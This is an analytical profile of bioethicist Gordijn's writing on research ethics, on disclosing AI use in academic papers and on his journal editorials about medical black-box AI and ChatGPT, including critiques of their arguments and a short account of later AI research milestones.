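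A team that included Gordijn also produced the Ethics Canvas, a tool that helps researchers discuss with each other the ethical impact of their work. It addresses the complaint that existing methods left too much to professional ethicists. Engineers might use it to ask whether software that advises a bank on loans is biased against a racial minority, a case Reijers raises in the introduction. But they would still need a way to decide what to do if the fairer version made less money.

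Gordijn also edited *The Ethics of Cybersecurity* (2020) with Markus Christen and Michele Loi. Cybersecurity was the review's example of a field where values conflict, since measures that make a network safer can also expose what its users are doing. The book appeared in *The International Library of Ethics, Law and Technology*, one of two series that list Gordijn as editor-in-chief, according to the ADAPT Centre.

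### Disclosing the use of AI in writing

Gordijn's recent joint work on AI concerns the narrower question of whether researchers should have to disclose that they used it to write a paper. He and eight other editors of bioethics and humanities journals wrote *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* (Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues, 2023). It dealt mainly with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. The editors held that an LLM cannot be an author, because it cannot be morally responsible, and that editors should not rely on AI alone to review papers. They also held that researchers should disclose how they had used AI and which content came from it, and that those in doubt about whether to disclose should do so. One reason was that LLMs often made factual errors and were very unreliable about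 citations.

Twenty months later, three of the nine had partly changed their minds. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) argued that authors who use AI only to improve the grammar, style and readability of their own text should not have to disclose it. Hosseini and Kristi Holmes wrote the first draft, and Gordijn helped with the investigation, checking and revision.

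They gave three main reasons. Nobody credits a spelling checker, and AI is becoming just as ordinary a part of word processors. Readers can't tell from a general note that ChatGPT helped which sentences to distrust, and adding a note to every sentence would be an absurd burden. Disclosure could also lead reviewers to guess that English is not the author's first language and judge the paper more harshly. They therefore proposed a voluntary checkbox on the submission form, with the answer hidden until publication.

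The reversal follows Gordijn and Cutter's 2014 advice to assess a technology early and revise the assessment as facts come in. But the case for voluntary disclosure is weaker than it looks. Journals could prevent reviewer bias by hiding disclosures until publication, so the worry about bias doesn't justify making them optional. The authors also argued that journals cannot enforce a rule when they cannot reliably detect AI text, but this applies equally to whole paragraphs written by AI, which they treated as more serious. The strongest of their three arguments is that general notes are useless.

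In *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues (2026) took a position between the two. They opposed making researchers submit every prompt and AI output, partly because this would further disadvantage already disadvantaged scholars, a point they credited to Hosseini and colleagues. But they wanted every manuscript to include a declaration about AI use, even when the author had used none, to make declaring it normal. Reviewers could still hold a "yes" against an author unless journals also hid the answer until publication.

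## Editing a journal with Henk ten Have, and the 2023 editorial on ChatGPT

Gordijn signed the 2023 statement on generative AI as a journal editor. His journal, *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy*, publishes work on bioethics and the philosophy of medicine, as well as history, law and sociology where they bear on health care. In *Ethical expertise revisited*, Gordijn and Dekkers (2008) introduced an issue that included a defence of the idea that people can be experts in ethics, a study of what staff in three Swedish hospitals meant by "just health care", a comparison of end-of-life decisions in India and Germany, and an account of Kant's influence on medicine.

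It is the official journal of the European Society for Philosophy of Medicine and Healthcare, in which Gordijn also holds office. In 2007 the society's board and the editors together decided to publish four issues a year. The first issue of that year included papers from a panel at the society's 2005 conference in Barcelona, and one of the papers in the June 2008 issue had won second prize in the society's essay contest for young scholars. The journal gives particular attention to work from Europe but accepts papers from anywhere.

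Readers downloaded the journal's articles about 545,000 times in 2024. Authors typically wait 13 days for a first decision, which is too short for most outside reviews, so the editors probably reject many papers without sending them out.

### Who edited it, and when

Ten Have earned degrees in medicine (1976) and philosophy (1983) at Leiden. He worked as a doctor for the city of Rotterdam and held a chair in Maastricht before coming to Nijmegen in 1991. He left for UNESCO in September 2003 and in 2010 became director of the Center for Healthcare Ethics at Duquesne University in Pittsburgh, according to a biography on the website of the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln.

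These moves probably explain the changes of editor. PhilArchive lists an editorial by ten Have from 2003 and one by Wim Dekkers, his Nijmegen colleague, from 2004. Volume 8 began in 2005 with a new cover and a note headed "Changes in the editorial team", which the Dutch national library lists in its catalogue. Gordijn wrote an opening piece for the second issue that year, and Dekkers one for the third. By 2007 Gordijn and Dekkers were calling themselves editors-in-chief, and they were still signing editorials together in July 2008.

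Gordijn and ten Have's earliest joint editorial appears to be *The language of medicine and bioethics*, from August 2010, the year ten Have started at Duquesne. Ten Have most likely stopped editing the journal because of his work at UNESCO and resumed afterwards. He and Gordijn were still joint editors-in-chief in 2025.

The editorials are short, often two pages, and many mainly introduce the papers in the issue. Some take up subjects Gordijn was already working on. For example, the journal carried an editorial on the ethics of geo-engineering in 2012, three years after he had warned about it in his inaugural lecture. Another, in 2017, was about science and commerce in academic publishing.

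Gordijn and ten Have also edited the *Handbook of Global Bioethics* (2014) and a book series, *Advances in Global Bioethics*. Gordijn has edited another series, *The International Library of Ethics, Law and Technology*, and co-founded a second journal, *Studies in Ethics, Law, and Technology*. In a 2008 editorial, the founders admitted they had wondered whether they were flying too close to the sun, like Icarus, by trying to bring together experts on everything from biotechnology to weapons.

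### Doctors and black boxes

Ten Have and Gordijn wrote about AI several months before ChatGPT came out. *Medicine and machines* (ten Have and Gordijn 2022) begins with the American physician Eric Topol, who predicts that patients will manage their own care with the help of AI and robots, and that doctors will lose control of medicine. The editors were unenthusiastic about this prediction, which reminded them of the ancient ideal that everyone should be their own doctor. They thought that ideal was prudent only as long as medicine was ineffective and could do harm.

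They accepted that machines already did many medical tasks faster and more efficiently than doctors. Algorithms could find tuberculosis in chest X-rays, for instance, which helps in places without a radiologist. But they worried, drawing on a paper by F. Funer in the same issue, that an algorithm may recommend a treatment although nobody can see why. A doctor has to justify advice to a particular patient and fit it to what that patient values, and can hardly do so without understanding the recommendation.

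They returned to the problem in July 2023 with *What's wrong with medical black box AI?* (a black box is a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect). The editorial cites Chan's *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), from their own journal, which describes a case where doctors may use such systems. The doctor makes a diagnosis, then consults the AI as a "co-pilot", and accepts its suggestion only after confirming it independently. Chan compares this to a writer using a spelling checker, a comparison that Gordijn and his co-authors later made for AI in academic writing. A co-pilot could have many errors to catch, since by one estimate that Chan cites, 5% of American adults who seek outpatient care each year experience a diagnostic error.

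This rule is sensible for oversights, which the doctor recognizes as soon as the AI flags them. It helps much less where the AI might be most valuable. If a system flags cancer in a scan that looks normal to every radiologist, the doctor can order a biopsy, but would be putting the patient through it solely because of the AI's output.

The 2022 editorial also discussed a proposal that researchers write papers in a standard format that machines can read, because there are now too many papers for people to keep up with. The editors doubted that this would suit a journal like theirs, which publishes a lot of conceptual work and does not prescribe the usual sequence of introduction, methods, results and discussion. They also asked whether anyone could tell which reasons and values lay behind a machine's interpretation of the literature. Eight months later, they had to consider machines as writers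 of papers as well as readers.

### A column about Greece

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it within a week. Gordijn and ten Have tried it too, and wrote about it in "ChatGPT: evolution or revolution?", their journal's first editorial of 2023.

On 19 December the editors asked ChatGPT for a column about modern Greece and its ambivalent relationship with its ancient past, in the style of the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman. Then they asked it to turn the column into a Shakespearean sonnet. They found the column fluent and pleasant to read, and admitted to feeling awe. With more use they noticed odd factual mistakes and a slightly annoying habit of recycling phrases. The narrator feels "a sense of ambivalence" in the first lines of both the column and the sonnet, though the editors had used the word "ambivalent" in their request.

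The test was good fun, but it had little to do with the editors' question of whether academic journals needed new policies. A newspaper column depends on style, and ChatGPT was already good at style. The editors do not report asking it to summarise a paper they knew well, find the weak step in an argument about euthanasia, or draft an abstract for their own journal. They could have tried any of these in a few minutes and learned more about what authors might soon submit.

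### The case for evolution

The editors first considered the view that ChatGPT is one more tool for academics. It can work as a search engine that answers questions directly instead of pointing to sources, write a first draft for someone who struggles to start writing, and help with brainstorming. It also gives wrong answers, is too sensitive to small changes in wording, is long-winded, and does not reliably clarify ambiguous requests. The editors took these faults from OpenAI's list and concluded that they limited the chatbot's use in research.

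The comparison with a search engine is weaker than it looks. Scholars need sources to check an answer, so a tool that omits them and is sometimes wrong leaves scholars without the means to catch its errors. Using it for the first draft is also a problem, at least in philosophy. A biologist who lets software draft the introduction still has the experiment, but a bioethicist works out most of an argument while writing it, so whoever produces the first draft may have done a good part of the research.

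The list of faults also can't support the conclusion, because it describes one version of one product in its first month. Whether a technology is developing gradually or is about to change everything depends on how fast its faults are disappearing, and we can't judge that from one version.

### The case for revolution

The other view is based on the speed of AI progress, which Gordijn and ten Have called exponential. They thought it wise to prepare for an LLM that could soon write papers good enough to pass peer review in respectable journals. In the longer term, AI might even take over whole areas of research. They pointed out that only a handful of people at first believed a computer could ever beat the best humans at chess, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. Lee retired three years later and called AI an entity that cannot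 be defeated. Gordijn and ten Have suggested that AI might likewise surpass humans at writing scientific papers.

The analogy works well against people who are sure that a machine will never do some particular thing, since chess experts were sure too. But it is a poor guide to what machines will do next. Chess and Go have fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result. An article on whether patients may sell a kidney has no such rules or clear result. Peer review doesn't provide one, because reviewers accept some bad papers and reject some good ones.

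Mathematics is much more like Go, because other people or a computer can check a proof step by step. If the analogy is right, AI should transform mathematics well before it transforms bioethics. The editors did not draw this distinction, although it would have been useful to readers of a bioethics journal.

### Were the old rules good enough?

Gordijn and ten Have said that a proper answer would need a systematic foresight study, and that until then they had to rely on common sense. This put them closer to the evolutionary view. They expected LLMs and scientists' work to develop together, ideally towards more specialised and trustworthy systems. They saw risks of factual error, plagiarism, fraud and copyright infringement, but thought most journals probably had policies robust enough to handle them. They added that journals should check this and adjust their policies if necessary.

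To their credit, the editors admitted how little evidence they had. But whether ChatGPT is an evolution or a revolution doesn't settle the policy question. Photo-editing software was an ordinary step in the development of research tools, and journals still had to write rules about doctored images. The editors also seem to have set aside their own warning. If it is wise to prepare for a model whose papers pass peer review, a policy that copes with ChatGPT as it was in December 2022 is not enough. This was an oddly relaxed conclusion for Gordijn, who had long argued for assessing technologies before they are in wide use, though his distrust of grand forecasts may partly explain it.

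They could have tested the old policies without a full foresight study by imagining some submissions. If an author sends in a paper with references that ChatGPT invented, existing rules on accuracy and fraud cover the case. If an author instead sends in a sound and original paper written entirely by a machine, there is no plagiarism in the usual sense, because no other writer has lost anything, and there may be no factual error. The only problem is that the named author did not write it, and a journal needs a rule about AI that specifies whether and when that matters.

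The editors had no reliable way to check whether a paper had a human author, and the editorial ends with a small joke about this. They recommend the papers in the issue, all of which, to the best of their knowledge, were written by humans.

By January 2023, some papers had already named ChatGPT as an author. That month Springer Nature, which publishes Gordijn's journal, announced that its journals would not accept an LLM as an author and that researchers should document their use of one. Gordijn and ten Have guessed in their editorial that existing policies would probably be enough, but later that year Gordijn signed the editors' joint statement, which called for new rules. Their advice to review the policies held up better. Springer Nature has since exempted authors from declaring AI use if they only use it to polish their own text, which is close to the position Gordijn took in 2025.

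### From writing papers to doing research

The near-term forecast also came true in part, little more than two years after the editorial. In March 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that a paper written entirely by its system had passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. The company had submitted three papers and withdrew the successful one before publication. This fell short of what the editors had described, because workshops are much easier to get into than respectable journals.

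What the editors had considered possible in the longer term, with a "who knows", has happened sooner than their tone suggested. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). Settling an eighty-year-old problem goes beyond what a search engine or a brainstorming partner does, and it fits the editors' own description of a revolutionary result. It also came in the kind of field where the comparison with Go would lead one to expect it.

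Choosing which experiment to run takes judgement about what is worth trying, but it is still closer to Go than it first appears, because a program can usually measure the outcome of a machine learning experiment. Sakana's system had already made some of these choices for its workshop paper, when it came up with its own hypotheses and experiments.

None of this shows that an AI can write a good paper in bioethics. A new argument about consent cannot be checked like a proof or improved against a score, and readers may disagree for years about whether it succeeds. That might protect the field from being taken over by AI, but it could also leave it more exposed than mathematics, because an editor with two weeks to decide has no quick way to tell a fluent, empty argument from a good one. The first thing Gordijn and ten Have noticed about the column on Greece was its fluency.

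Gordijn returned to the subject in *The future of AI* (2024), an editorial subtitled "navigating between fear and euphoria". Outside the journal's editorials, he does not appear to have taken a public position on superintelligence, catastrophic risks from AI or AI legislation.
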